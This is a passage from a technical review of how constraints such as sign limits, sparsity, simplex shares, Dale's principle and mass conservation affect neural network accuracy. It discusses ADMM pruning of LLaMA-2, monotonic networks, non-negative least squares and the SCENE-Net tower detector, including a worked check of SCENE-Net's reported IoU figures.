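In *Training Logical Neural Networks By Primal–Dual Methods For Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Lu, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue that projected gradient descent can't easily enforce such constraints, and they train the multipliers along with the weights. They also derive a rate of convergence to Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, where the slopes of the loss and the active constraints balance and no inequality has a negative multiplier. For a non-convex problem, such a point may not be the best solution.

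Slides by Chen, Sambidi and Noronha (2022), in *Training LNNs by Prime-Dual Methods for NSR*, set out the inexact ADMM algorithm from that work. Its two groups of variables are the weights and biases on one side and the thresholds on the other. With either group fixed, the gate inequalities are linear in the other. Each round has three steps:

1. Reduce the augmented Lagrangian over the weights and biases, with an extra term that keeps them close to their previous values.
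2. Do the same for the thresholds.
3. Add a multiple of each violation to its multiplier, and replace any negative multiplier with 0.

"Inexact" means the first two steps stop before reaching the minimum. The method keeps no projected copy that satisfies the gate inequalities, so the weights, unlike $\mu$ in the two-share example, may violate them until training converges.

On a toy problem where the product of two unknown vectors had to stay between 1 and 2, inexact ADMM converged much faster than an inexact augmented Lagrangian method, which also diverged when its inner steps were large.

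The test on real data compared projected gradient descent with two versions of inexact ADMM, one that learned $\alpha$ and one that kept it fixed, on the congressional voting records, a standard dataset with 435 records and 16 attributes. All three reached a similar loss. Projected gradient descent ended with logical inconsistencies, while the ADMM versions satisfied the constraints better, and the one that learned $\alpha$ did best. Both the loss and the constraint violation oscillated somewhat during ADMM training, according to the slides because of the opposing updates of weights and multipliers.

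On this dataset, ADMM satisfied the constraints better with little or no increase in loss. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small dataset, and the slides show curves but give no numbers for accuracy or violation. The baseline was probably also weak. A true projection onto the gate inequalities leaves no violation, so the projected runs presumably enforced only simpler limits, such as non-negative weights. A fairer comparison would fix $\alpha$ and solve a quadratic program for each neuron. The same program could repair the ADMM network after training, once $\alpha$ has its final value.

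### Sparse and discrete weights

ADMM suits limits on the number of non-zero weights because the projection only has to keep the largest entries of $\theta+u$ and set the rest to zero. Researchers have used it this way for about a decade. *A Convergent ADMM Framework for Efficient Neural Network Training* (2021) cites 2016 work on sparse convolutional networks, and Lavado and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Ye and colleagues that removes weights in stages.

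Many later methods for language models prune one layer at a time, choosing the remaining weights so that the layer's outputs stay close to the original ones. This saves memory, but errors accumulate from layer to layer, and matching the old outputs is a different goal from predicting text well. Lee and colleagues' method, ELSA, instead applies ADMM to the whole model and its real training loss.

ELSA changes the projection so that it considers the effect of a weight as well as its size. It keeps the weights with the largest values of

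$$F_i\,(\theta_i+u_i)^2,$$

where $F_i$ estimates how sharply the loss curves as weight $i$ changes. A weight of 0.2 with a curvature of 10 scores 0.4, so it survives ahead of a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1, which scores 0.25. The estimate costs almost nothing, because Adam already keeps a running average of each squared gradient.

The experiments measure perplexity on text from Wikipedia. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lower is better, and the unpruned LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights scores 5.47. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compare several ways of pruning it, with accuracy averaged over seven question-answering and reasoning tasks:

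| Method | Perplexity, 70% zeros | Accuracy, 70% zeros | Perplexity, 90% zeros | Accuracy, 90% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM, one layer at a time | 20.56 | 44.2% | 400.5 | 31.9% |
| ALPS, also one layer at a time | 19.39 | 45.0% | 248.8 | 32.0% |
| ELSA, ADMM on the whole model | 13.20 | 46.2% | 26.97 | 38.5% |
| BEST, gradual pruning without ADMM | 7.52 | 52.1% | 11.60 | 42.3% |

At 90% zeros, ADMM gives a perplexity of 400 when applied layer by layer and 27 when applied to the whole model. The loss evidently matters far more than the solver. Additional training alone doesn't explain ELSA's result. When Lee and colleagues pruned the model in one step with a simpler method, Wanda, and then retrained all the remaining weights for a similar time, they got a perplexity of 42.4.

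ELSA also needs more memory, since ADMM stores $\mu$ and $u$ alongside $\theta$. For a model with 27 billion weights, Lee and colleagues stored $\mu$ with 8 bits per weight and $u$ with 16. Together with a compressed version of Adam, this cut the memory for these extra quantities by 55%.

BEST, the method of Jang and colleagues, comes from largely the same team and uses no multipliers or second copy of the weights. It removes weights gradually, quickly at first and more slowly near the target, and trains the remaining ones throughout. It ranks weights by the estimated curvature times the squared weight, almost the same score that ELSA uses. BEST never restores a weight it has removed, whereas ADMM can, as it did in the example with one permitted weight.

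BEST used about eight times as much training text as ELSA in the table, so those figures exaggerate its advantage. Jang and colleagues also ran BEST on the same 67 million tokens as ELSA. With 95% of the weights at zero, BEST reached a perplexity of 24.3 in 1.74 hours, and ELSA reached 38.9 in 1.87 hours. With the full 524 million tokens, BEST reached 13.5. Both methods meet the limit on non-zero weights exactly, so the equal-data run shows that ADMM produced a worse network under the same hard constraint.

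For discrete weights, the second copy can fix a problem with projecting after every small step. Under that method, a weight of 1 with a best fit of 2.3 kept returning to 1 because each step was too small to change the rounded value. ADMM with $\rho=1$ moves $\theta$ to 1.65 in the first round, so $\mu$ becomes 2, the nearest whole number to the best fit, and stays there. But with $\rho=10$, $\mu$ never leaves 1.

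A large network may not need this. Jang and colleagues simply rounded the remaining weights of a pruned model that originally had 8 billion. Rounding to 8 bits barely changed its perplexity. Rounding to 4 bits, which allows at most 16 levels, raised it by 0.41 when 70% of the weights were zero and by 0.18 when 90% were. But in a score sheet with three findings, rounding even one weight can change a decision, so it makes more sense to account for the rounding during training, or to try every combination of points when there are only a few.

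## Why a constraint lowers accuracy, and when it does not

Even a perfect solver can only find the best weights in the feasible set. How well those weights predict depends on which weights the constraint excludes and how much data there is for choosing among those it allows.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse this without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked some classifiers as interpretable before seeing the training data, and that training must choose one of those. The risk $R$ of a classifier is its probability of misclassifying a new example. Write $R^*$ for the lowest risk in the allowed set, $\hat h$ for the allowed classifier with the fewest training errors, and $h$ for the one that training returns. Then

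$$R(h)=\underbrace{R^*}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-R^*}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(h)-R(\hat h)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

A constraint can't reduce the approximation error, because the best classifier in a smaller set is never better than the best in the larger one. It can raise or lower the other two parts.

Some constraints leave the approximation error unchanged because they rule out some weight values but none of the functions the network can represent. For example, a ReLU network can be required to have incoming weight vectors of length 1 at every hidden neuron, because its weights can be rescaled to meet this constraint without changing its output.

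### When the set excludes the right function

Requiring non-negative weights limits a ReLU network to functions that never decrease and are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below the graph. The input has both properties. Taking sums with non-negative weights, adding a bias and applying ReLU all preserve them, so the outputs of every layer have them too.

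Take the function $\min(x,1)$ for $x$ between 0 and 2. It rises to 1 and then stays flat, as the output of a saturated sensor does. Suppose a non-negative ReLU network $f$ stays within $e$ of it everywhere. Then $f(0)\le e$ and $f(2)\le 1+e$, so convexity gives

$$f(1)\le\tfrac12\big(f(0)+f(2)\big)\le\tfrac12+e.$$

But $f(1)$ must also be at least $1-e$. Both can hold only if $1-e\le\tfrac12+e$, so $e$ is at least 0.25. Adding width, depth, data or training can't reduce $e$ below this bound. The line $0.5x+0.25$ achieves exactly 0.25, so the bound can't be improved.

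An unconstrained network represents the target exactly as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, with two neurons and one negative weight. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) notes that a constrained network's approximation can be arbitrarily poor for a badly chosen target. For example, multiplying this target by 100 raises the constrained network's minimum error to 25.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, tested the effect on $\cos x+x$, which never decreases but isn't convex. An unconstrained network learned the curve, but a ReLU network with non-negative weights could not, even when its layers were doubled from 128 to 256 neurons. The ReLU network also had the worst training loss of the four designs they compared.

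The simulated tests of xNN described earlier may show a similar but smaller loss of accuracy on the target that didn't fit the network's assumptions.

### Restoring the missing functions

Designers who want an output that never falls as an input rises can keep that guarantee and change the activation instead. The reflection of ReLU is $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, or $\min(z,0)$. It also never decreases, but it bends the other way, and it produces the problem function directly:

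$$\min(x,1)=1+\min(x-1,0).$$

Alternating the two activations lets the network represent many more functions. With non-negative weights, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\min(100x,0)+1)$ is 0 up to $x=-0.01$, climbs to 1 at $x=0$ and stays there. Sums of such steps can approximate any increasing curve. Sartor and colleagues prove that, for any number of inputs, four layers are enough to match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points. Earlier constructions used step-shaped activations, which don't work with gradient training because they are flat almost everywhere.

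Networks with only non-positive weights can also represent non-decreasing functions. For example, the network $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a weight of −1 in each of its two layers and equals $\min(x,1)$. The two negative weights reverse the function's direction twice, so it is still non-decreasing, but they also reflect the ReLU, making it flat above a threshold instead of below one. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers of non-positive weights with ordinary ReLU can approximate any non-decreasing function, which non-negative weights with the same activation cannot do.

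The method they recommend removes the sign constraint altogether. Each layer computes

$$W^+\sigma(x)+W^-\sigma(-x)+b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps the positive weights, $W^-$ keeps the negative ones, and $\sigma$ is an activation that never decreases. Every term then rises or stays level as $x$ rises, whatever the sign of its weight. With ReLU, a weight of −0.5 contributes $-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which climbs towards 0 and then stays flat. The sign now selects the shape of the response, so anyone who reads a negative weight as evidence against the output will get it backwards.

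They compared this switch with other methods on five datasets. Only some of the inputs had a required direction:

| Dataset | Inputs with a required direction | Measure | Non-negative weights with sigmoid | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, criminal records | 4 of 13 | Accuracy | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Loan Defaulter | 5 of 28 | Accuracy | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Heart Disease | 2 of 13 | Accuracy | 89% | 94% |
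| Blog Feedback | 8 of 280 | Root mean squared error | 0.154 | 0.149 |
| AutoMPG, fuel economy | 3 of 7 | Mean squared error | 10.31 | 7.34 |

The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation with outputs between 0 and 1, avoids the convexity problem and does nearly as well as the switch on three of the datasets. But a network of sigmoids has a bounded output, so it can't continue a rising trend beyond the training range. Every method in the table guarantees monotonicity, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by imposing the constraint. The curve $\cos x+x$ is better evidence of that loss, because the comparison there includes an unconstrained network. The switch with 256 neurons nearly matched that network's training loss.

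Even when a constrained network can represent a function, it may have to be larger than an unconstrained one. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) proves that networks with non-negative weights can need far more neurons to approximate the same monotone function. The extra neurons make a white-box network harder to interpret, because a reader has to understand every one.

### When a constraint reduces overfitting

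A constraint may improve predictions even when it is slightly wrong. Suppose a model has one weight, and the data give an unbiased estimate of it with normally distributed noise. The constrained version replaces a negative estimate with 0. The table gives the expected squared error of each version:

| True weight | Standard error of the estimate | Free weight | Non-negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
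| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0101 |

With little data, the constraint nearly halves the error, even if the true weight is negative and the constraint excludes it. With about 100 times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.05. At that point, the constraint barely changes the error if it is correct, but makes the error four times as large if it excludes the true weight.

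Dziugaite and colleagues reach the same conclusion for classifiers in general. They measure a set's flexibility by its VC dimension, the size of the largest group of examples that the set can label in every possible way. With $m$ training examples, the gap between training error and risk is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{VC dimension}}{m}},$$

apart from a term for the desired confidence. A constraint can't raise the VC dimension, so it never worsens this guarantee. If $m$ far exceeds the VC dimension of the free set, there is hardly any overfitting to remove, and what remains is the approximation cost.

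If the free set contains an almost perfect classifier, its generalization gap can shrink like $1/m$ in the number of examples $m$, instead of $1/\sqrt m$. A constraint that excludes this classifier also removes the faster rate. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, a free set of dimension 100 then has a gap of about 0.01, while a constrained set of dimension 10 has a gap of about 0.03. The constrained set is less accurate both because its best classifier is worse and because its gap is larger.

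Score sheets show how large the guaranteed benefit can be. Rudin and Carlson give a simple bound for a finite set of $|F|$ models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, none of them has a true error that exceeds its training error by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|F|+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Ten findings worth −5 to 5 points each, with a fixed threshold, allow about 26 billion score sheets. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is about 12 percentage points. Ten weights stored with 32 bits each give a limit of about 34 points. These are ceilings, and a linear model with ten free weights usually overfits much less than the second figure suggests.

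### Regression with a known sign

The best-developed theory concerns linear regression with more weights than observations. Unconstrained least squares fails in this case because infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, including the noise. The usual remedy is a penalty on the weights. Meinshausen (2012), in *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression*, and Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, independently showed that constraining the weights to be non-negative can be enough without a penalty.

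Let $\Sigma$ hold the average product of every pair of inputs, with each input scaled so that its average square is 1. The main condition is that some positive number $\nu$ satisfies

$$\beta^\top\Sigma\beta\ \ge\ \nu\Big(\sum_k\beta_k\Big)^2$$

for all non-negative weights $\beta$. The left side is the model's average squared output. If $\nu$ is 0.25 and the average squared output is 1, the weights can't sum to more than 2. The constraint therefore acts like a cap on the total weight, although nobody has set one. Free weights have no such cap, because large weights of opposite sign can cancel.

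The condition holds whenever every pair of inputs has an average product of at least $\nu$, as it may for pixel brightnesses and other non-negative measurements. Meinshausen proves that, if the true weights are non-negative and the non-zero ones aren't too small, the absolute errors in the weights then sum to at most

$$K\Big(\frac5\nu+\frac4{\sqrt\phi}\Big)\frac{s\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

with high probability. Here $s$ is the number of non-zero true weights, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $n$ is the number of observations. The number of inputs affects only $K$, which at 95% confidence rises from 3.8 for 100 inputs to 4.9 for 10,000.

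The constant $\phi$ falls to zero if a relevant input has an exact duplicate, which makes the bound uninformative. Slawski and Hein bound the prediction error without $\phi$, so a model with duplicate inputs may still predict well. For targets that no non-negative weights can match, their bound limits how much the error exceeds that of the best non-negative fit.

They also identify cases in which non-negativity has little or no effect. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the constraint sets about half of the purely noisy weights to zero, which halves the overfitting. If the dataset includes a negated copy of every input, the constraint has no effect, because a positive weight on "minus temperature", for example, is equivalent to a negative weight on "temperature".

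Slawski and Hein simulated recovering a five-spike signal from 100 noisy measurements, with 200 candidate positions for the spikes. Over 100 repetitions, non-negative least squares predicted the underlying signal about as well as the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Both did much better than ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. The lasso with a non-negativity constraint did slightly better still. Comparing it with the ordinary lasso is the closest to a clean test of the constraint, because the penalty stays the same. The true spikes were all positive, so the constraint did not rule out the correct solution, and the test data covered the same range as the training data.

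Meinshausen simulated networks in which some internal nodes lose part of the flow, like leaking pipes, and only the ends can be measured. A leak can't be negative. In one network with 78 internal nodes and 22 measured ends, non-negative least squares located both leaks. Across 1,000 scenarios, adding a cap on the total weight generally reduced the number of leaks it identified correctly, so the sign constraint already restricted the weights enough.

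### The argument from many good models

Rudin and Carlson write that an accurate, interpretable model can "pretty much always" be found. They point out that in many domains almost all machine learning methods perform similarly. If many models predict almost equally well, it seems likely that at least one of them is interpretable. Dziugaite and colleagues cite theoretical work by Semenova and Rudin on detecting when such simpler models exist. In their own account, this is the case where the constraint adds little approximation error compared with how much it reduces overfitting.

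The argument is plausible, but having many good models doesn't guarantee that any of them satisfies a particular constraint. In the two-detector example, infinitely many weight pairs have a loss of at most 0.02. They fill a circle of radius 0.2 around $(0.9, 0.4)$, but the nearest valid shares are 0.21 from its center, so none of these pairs is valid. Raising the loss limit to 0.0225 admits exactly one valid pair. Likewise, infinitely many networks stay within 0.2 of $\min(x,1)$, but none of them is a ReLU network with non-negative weights.

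A good model may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three lists of conditions, which applies if every condition on at least one list holds. Such a rule is easy to read, but no efficient algorithm can learn rules in this form in general, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. Learning becomes efficient if the program may instead express the rule as one long list of three-part "or" conditions that must all hold, just as "(a and b) or c" equals "(a or c) and (b or c)". With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 8,000 possible conditions of this kind. The rewritten form needs more data and is harder to read.

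When many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, a constraint lowers accuracy little, but the resulting weights can be arbitrary, which makes them hard to interpret. For example, if two inputs are identical, the data don't determine how their combined weight should be split between them.

### When the constraint makes training harder

A constrained network may also be less accurate than its constraint allows, because the constraint can make training harder. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs of 1, and its initial weights have size 0.1. If the signs of the weights are random, the terms largely cancel, and their sum typically has a size of about 1. If all the weights are positive, the sum is 10. The slope of a sigmoid there is about 0.00005, compared with 0.25 at zero, so hardly any gradient gets through. With ReLU the gradient gets through, but the sums grow from layer to layer.

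Sartor and colleagues measured this in networks 128 neurons wide, averaging over 20 random starts. The table shows the average size of the gradient before training:

| Design | 4 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 0.0019 | 0.00099 |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | 3.54 | 3,311 |
| Switch | 0.010 | 1.259 |

On $\cos x+x$, the sigmoid network learned more slowly than the switch, although both can represent the curve. Replacing the sigmoid with a ReLU capped at 6 left no gradient. Non-positive weights can also leave a neuron without a gradient. The network $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ needs an inner bias of 1, but if training starts from a bias of 0, the neuron outputs 0 for every $x$ from 0 to 2 and never learns.

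*Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019) compares several formulas for keeping weights non-negative, including the square and the absolute value, and finds that the choice affects how often training converges. All of them allow the same weights, so any resulting loss of accuracy comes entirely from training.

Networks with excitatory and inhibitory neurons are a useful test because their constraint excludes little. By Dale's principle, a biological neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. In an artificial network, this means that all of a neuron's outgoing weights have the same sign. A network constrained this way can reproduce any unconstrained network if it has twice as many neurons, because it can use two copies of each original neuron, one for the positive outgoing weights and one for the negative ones. If the constraint lowers accuracy much more than halving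 the number of neurons would, this suggests a problem with training rather than with what the network can represent.

*Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks* (2018) reports that freezing the sign of every weight dramatically slowed learning, even when the signs were frozen late in training. After 300,000 batches, many weights in the unconstrained network were still changing sign. *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* (2024) reports that imposing Dale's principle typically lowers performance slightly.

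In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of accuracy to two choices in earlier designs. Those designs fixed each neuron's type before training, and they drew the initial weights from distributions that can make a recurrent network unstable. A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself at each step, so a pattern that grows by a factor of 1.5 per step is about 58 times as large after ten steps.

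Their network, EISep, writes the recurrent weights as

$$W=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_0)\,D,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with one sign per neuron. During training each sign is a number between −1 and 1 that the gradient can adjust, and in the finished network it is exactly −1 or 1. The entries of $W_0$ start from an ordinary bell curve, which ReLU cuts off at zero.

On 20 simulated tasks of memory and decision-making, EISep matched an unconstrained network of the same kind and did better than earlier designs that obey Dale's principle. That comparison used EISep's best learning rate, 0.01, while the unconstrained network did best at 0.005. EISep also forgot less in a harder test, where the networks learned four tasks in turn, each at its own best rate. It earned higher rewards in two simulated control problems, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged figure run.

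Learnable signs enlarge the feasible set a little, but probably not enough to explain the improvement. Neurons in a layer are interchangeable, so the functions the network can represent depend on how many neurons are inhibitory, not on which ones. Letting a neuron change type helps mainly by giving training more ways to reach a good solution.

*Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (Abel and Ullman, 2026) reports substantial gains over comparable ordinary networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Its design replaces each hidden neuron with a small circuit that has two non-negative outputs, one for positive values and one for negative. A value of 2 becomes $(2,0)$, and −2 becomes $(0,2)$. The circuit provides the negated copies that make a sign constraint harmless in regression, but it also doubles the number of channels. The gains may therefore come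 from the new architecture rather than the fixed signs.

When a constrained network has a higher training loss than the free one, training may have missed a better network that satisfies the constraint, or no such network may exist. An easy check is to retrain from other starting weights and with another way of enforcing the constraint. A lower loss shows that the first training run missed a better network. Otherwise, the set of networks that the constraint allows may be too small, though only an argument like the one for $\min(x,1)$ can settle that.

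### Mixtures, materials and rivers

*TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) provides a more direct test of constraints on shares. It studies systems that shift gradually between known regimes, such as a person going from walking to running. A network first learns each regime from labelled examples. A least-squares calculation then estimates each regime's share at every time step of an unlabelled transition. The constraint applies to these estimates, so the trained network is the same with or without it.

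The comparison used 500 simulated transitions, each 50 steps long and involving three regimes. The training data included the regimes but none of the transitions. Estimates restricted to the simplex had a correlation of 0.956 with the true shares. Unrestricted estimates had a correlation of 0.971, but they ranged from −0.10 to 1.01, and at 18% of the time steps at least one regime had a negative share. Fan and colleagues point out that "negative running" has no interpretation.

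The loss of 0.015 is small but surprising. The true shares lie on the simplex, so moving each free estimate to the nearest valid point can't take it further from the truth, although it can still lower the correlation. The constrained estimates ranged only from 0.03 to 0.86, whereas projecting the free estimates onto the simplex would have turned many of the negative values into exact zeros. The procedure seems to have compressed the shares, which may explain some of the loss.

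Shares that satisfy the constraint can still be wrong. When Fan and colleagues added duplicate regimes to the model, the correlation fell to 0.553 for transitions that involved the duplicates. The predicted behaviour of the system stayed accurate, because two identical regimes have the same combined effect however a share is divided between them.

In mechanics, the main risk lies outside the training range. Alheit and colleagues tested their network of non-negative energy terms on simulated materials with known laws. When the network's possible terms included the true ones, training recovered the law almost exactly. When a term was missing, the network kept the terms it shared with the true law and approximated the rest. These tests compare the result with the true law, not with a network that allows negative weights, so they measure accuracy but not the constraint's effect on it.

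Some of the laws contained exponential terms, which describe tissue that stiffens sharply when stretched. These terms led to large errors when the training data didn't reach the stretches at which the stiffening sets in. At $x=0.1$, the terms $x$ and $e^x-1$ are 0.1 and 0.105, which are hard to distinguish in noisy data, but at $x=3$ they are 3 and 19. The constraint doesn't help to choose between them because it allows both terms with non-negative weights.

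*MC-LSTM* (2021) uses real river data to compare an ordinary LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells, with a version constrained to conserve mass. Rain enters the constrained network's cells as a quantity of water. At each step, the network divides the water in each cell into fractions that sum to 1, so it neither creates nor destroys water. The experiment trained ten constrained networks on ten years of data from 447 river basins and averaged their predictions of river flow. Both kinds of network were tested on the same basins they were trained on.

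The usual score in hydrology is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average flow. The mass-conserving network scored slightly lower than the LSTM but higher than every other mass-conserving model in the comparison. It did significantly better than the LSTM on flows in the top 2% for each basin, which matter most for flood warnings, and also on low flows and overall bias. It probably did better on floods because it must account for all the water from an extreme storm, while an ordinary LSTM has no such constraint and can underestimate the peak.

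The constraint also changed what the values in the memory cells mean. Some cells in both kinds of network track the snow in a basin, although neither network receives snow measurements. These values have an arbitrary scale in the LSTM, but in the mass-conserving network they are amounts of stored water, which a hydrologist can compare with the snow on the ground.

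## Experiments on networks built from geometric operators

Research groups in Italy and Portugal have built several networks from GENEOs, including SCENE-Net, the small network for detecting power-line towers in laser scans. These networks need constraints on their radii and shares, so their papers are an obvious place to look for how much such constraints reduce accuracy.

### Why the mixing weights are shares

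A GENEO turns one function into another. For example, it might turn an image, which gives each pixel a brightness, into a map that gives each pixel a score. It has to meet two conditions. The first is equivariance. If $g$ is one of the chosen symmetries, such as a shift, and $T(g)$ is the matching change to the output, then every input $\varphi$ satisfies

$$F(\varphi\circ g)=F(\varphi)\circ T(g).$$

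If the whole scene moves ten metres east, a tower detector's scores move ten metres east and don't otherwise change. The second condition is non-expansiveness:

$$\max|F(\varphi_1)-F(\varphi_2)|\ \le\ \max|\varphi_1-\varphi_2|.$$

If two images differ by at most 0.1 at every pixel, their scores also differ by at most 0.1.

Any weighted sum of GENEOs is equivariant, because if every operator follows a shift, so does their sum. But a sum with weights $\lambda_i$ can enlarge a difference by a factor of up to $\sum_i|\lambda_i|$. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, this bound is exactly 1, so the sum is also non-expansive and therefore a GENEO. *GENEOnet* (Bocchi, Frosini and colleagues, 2025) relies on this result to build a network out of simple operators.

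Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 also sum to 1, but their absolute values total 2, so a mixture with these weights can double the difference between two inputs. This happens, for example, if one operator returns a row of numbers unchanged and the other moves it one place to the left. A row that contains 1 followed by −1, with zeros elsewhere, differs from a row of zeros by at most 1 at any position. At the position of the 1, the first operator returns 1 and the second returns −1, so the mixture gives $1.5\times1-0.5\times(-1)=2$, while the row of zeros still gives 0. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the largest difference between the outputs is 0.75.

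However, non-expansiveness doesn't require weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. *An Algebraic Representation Theorem for Linear GENEOs in Machine Learning* (Conti, Frosini and Quercioli, 2026) proves that, under a mild condition on the symmetries, a linear operator on finite data is a GENEO exactly when it is a suitably symmetric weighted sum of rearrangements of the input, with absolute weights that total at most 1. Weights of 0.5 and −0.5 meet this limit, and so do weights of 0.3 and 0.3. The simplex excludes both pairs, so a designer who only wants non-expansiveness could allow the larger set and might lose less accuracy.

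### Three shapes and eleven numbers

Lavado and colleagues divide each scan into a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 small boxes, called voxels. A voxel has the value 1 if it contains any laser points and 0 otherwise. Each detector is a block of numbers that slides over the grid, multiplies the voxels it covers and adds up the products. A conventional convolutional network, or CNN, trains every number in such a block. SCENE-Net calculates them from a formula. For the cylinder, the entry at distance $d$ from the vertical axis is

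$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(d^2-r^2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $r$ is the radius and $\sigma$ sets how blurred the wall is. With both equal to 1, the entry is 1 at a distance of 1, 0.61 on the axis and 0.01 at a distance of 2. The program then shifts the entries so that they sum to zero, which means that a uniformly filled region scores nothing.

Training adjusts these numbers:

| Part | Trained numbers | Count |
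|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | Radius, blur | 2 |
| Arrow (a cylinder with a cone on top) | Radius, blur, cone radius, cone slope | 4 |
| Negative sphere | Radius, blur, strength | 3 |
| Mixing weights | Shares of the cylinder and the arrow | 2 |

The sphere's share is 1 minus the other two, so the shares always sum to 1. Since a share can't be negative, the sphere's formula includes a minus sign. The network passes the mixture through tanh, replaces negative values with 0, and detects a tower wherever the result reaches a threshold. Neither tanh nor the replacement of negative values can enlarge a difference between two values, because the slopes of both functions never exceed 1.

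Lavado and colleagues add a linear penalty with a coefficient of 5 to keep the trained numbers and the sphere's share non-negative. Lavado, Micheletti and colleagues (2025) report in *SCENE-Net*, a later version of the work, that all the shares ended up non-negative and the penalty fell to zero.

They didn't use softmax because, in their view, it exaggerates small differences between scores and tends to favour one detector. They give no experiment on this. Softmax can produce any set of positive weights that sum to 1, so the objection can only concern how the weights change during training. They also say their approach makes it easy to encourage sparsity by penalising the sum of the absolute weights. But for non-negative weights that sum to 1, this sum is always 1, so the penalty would have no effect.

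### What the trained numbers mean

Eight of the eleven parameters can change sign without changing the results of the published formulas: the radii of the cylinder, arrow and sphere, their three blurs, and the two parameters that describe the cone. Requiring these eight to be non-negative therefore removes only duplicate detectors, so it can't make the best achievable network worse. Only the limits on the sphere's strength and on the shares can make it worse.

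Another problem with the cone is that its radius $r_c$ and slope $\beta$ appear in the formula only through the product $r_c\tan(\beta\pi)$. A radius of 1 with a slope of 0.25 gives the same detector as a radius of 2 with a slope of about 0.148. Both pairs are admissible, and no amount of data could distinguish between them. A reader can therefore rely only on the product, and SCENE-Net effectively has ten trained parameters.

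A detector's contribution to the network's output is its share multiplied by its own output, so a large share doesn't imply a large contribution. In the trained network, the negative sphere has a share of 76.34%, and Lavado and colleagues conclude that it holds this much of the weight on the output. Their pictures of the detectors' responses show that the arrow produces most of the activation and that the sphere's values are smaller. Both findings can be true. For example, if the arrow had a share of 0.2 and an output of 1, and the sphere had a share of 0.76 and an output of −0.1, they would contribute 0.2 and −0.076. The constraint fixes the scale of the shares but not the scale of the detectors' outputs, and the sphere's trained strength directly changes the scale of its output.

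### Results on power-line towers

The main test used 2,823 samples from TS40K, a collection of laser scans of the European countryside. Each sample contains a tower and the ground around it. Lavado and colleagues trained on 20% of the samples and tested on 70%. For comparison, they trained a CNN of similar design with 2,190 free parameters, a count that matches three 9 × 9 × 9 blocks of weights plus three biases.

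The experiments measure precision, recall and intersection over union (IoU). Precision is the fraction of voxels the network classifies as tower that are labelled tower. Recall is the fraction of voxels labelled tower that the network classifies as tower. IoU is the number of voxels both classified and labelled as tower, divided by the number classified or labelled as tower.

| Network | Precision | Recall | Published IoU | Tower IoU implied by precision and recall |
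|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCENE-Net | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| CNN | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The IoU values in the last column can be worked out by counting voxels. For every 100 labelled tower voxels, SCENE-Net detects 13 and adds about 3 false positives. The overlap is 13 and the union is 103, so the IoU is 0.13. The CNN detects 26 and adds about 33 false positives, so its IoU is 26/133, or 0.20. Averaging over scans could change these figures slightly, but the IoU of a class can never exceed its recall, in one scan or on average, so a tower IoU of 0.58 is impossible with a recall of 0.13.

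The published figures probably average the IoU of the towers with that of the background, which is close to 1 because nearly all voxels are background. This would give about 0.56 for SCENE-Net, which is near the published value, and 0.60 for the CNN, which is too high and wrongly puts the CNN ahead of SCENE-Net. Lavado and colleagues also give an IoU of 0 for versions of SCENE-Net that detect no towers, although averaging in the background would give about 0.5. No single definition of IoU seems to fit all the published figures.

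The 2025 paper nevertheless labels 58.0% as "Tower IoU" and compares it with 65.1% for Point Transformer V3, a conventional network with 46.2 million parameters. By that comparison, the 11-parameter network trails by about seven percentage points, but the gap is far larger if the precision and recall are right.

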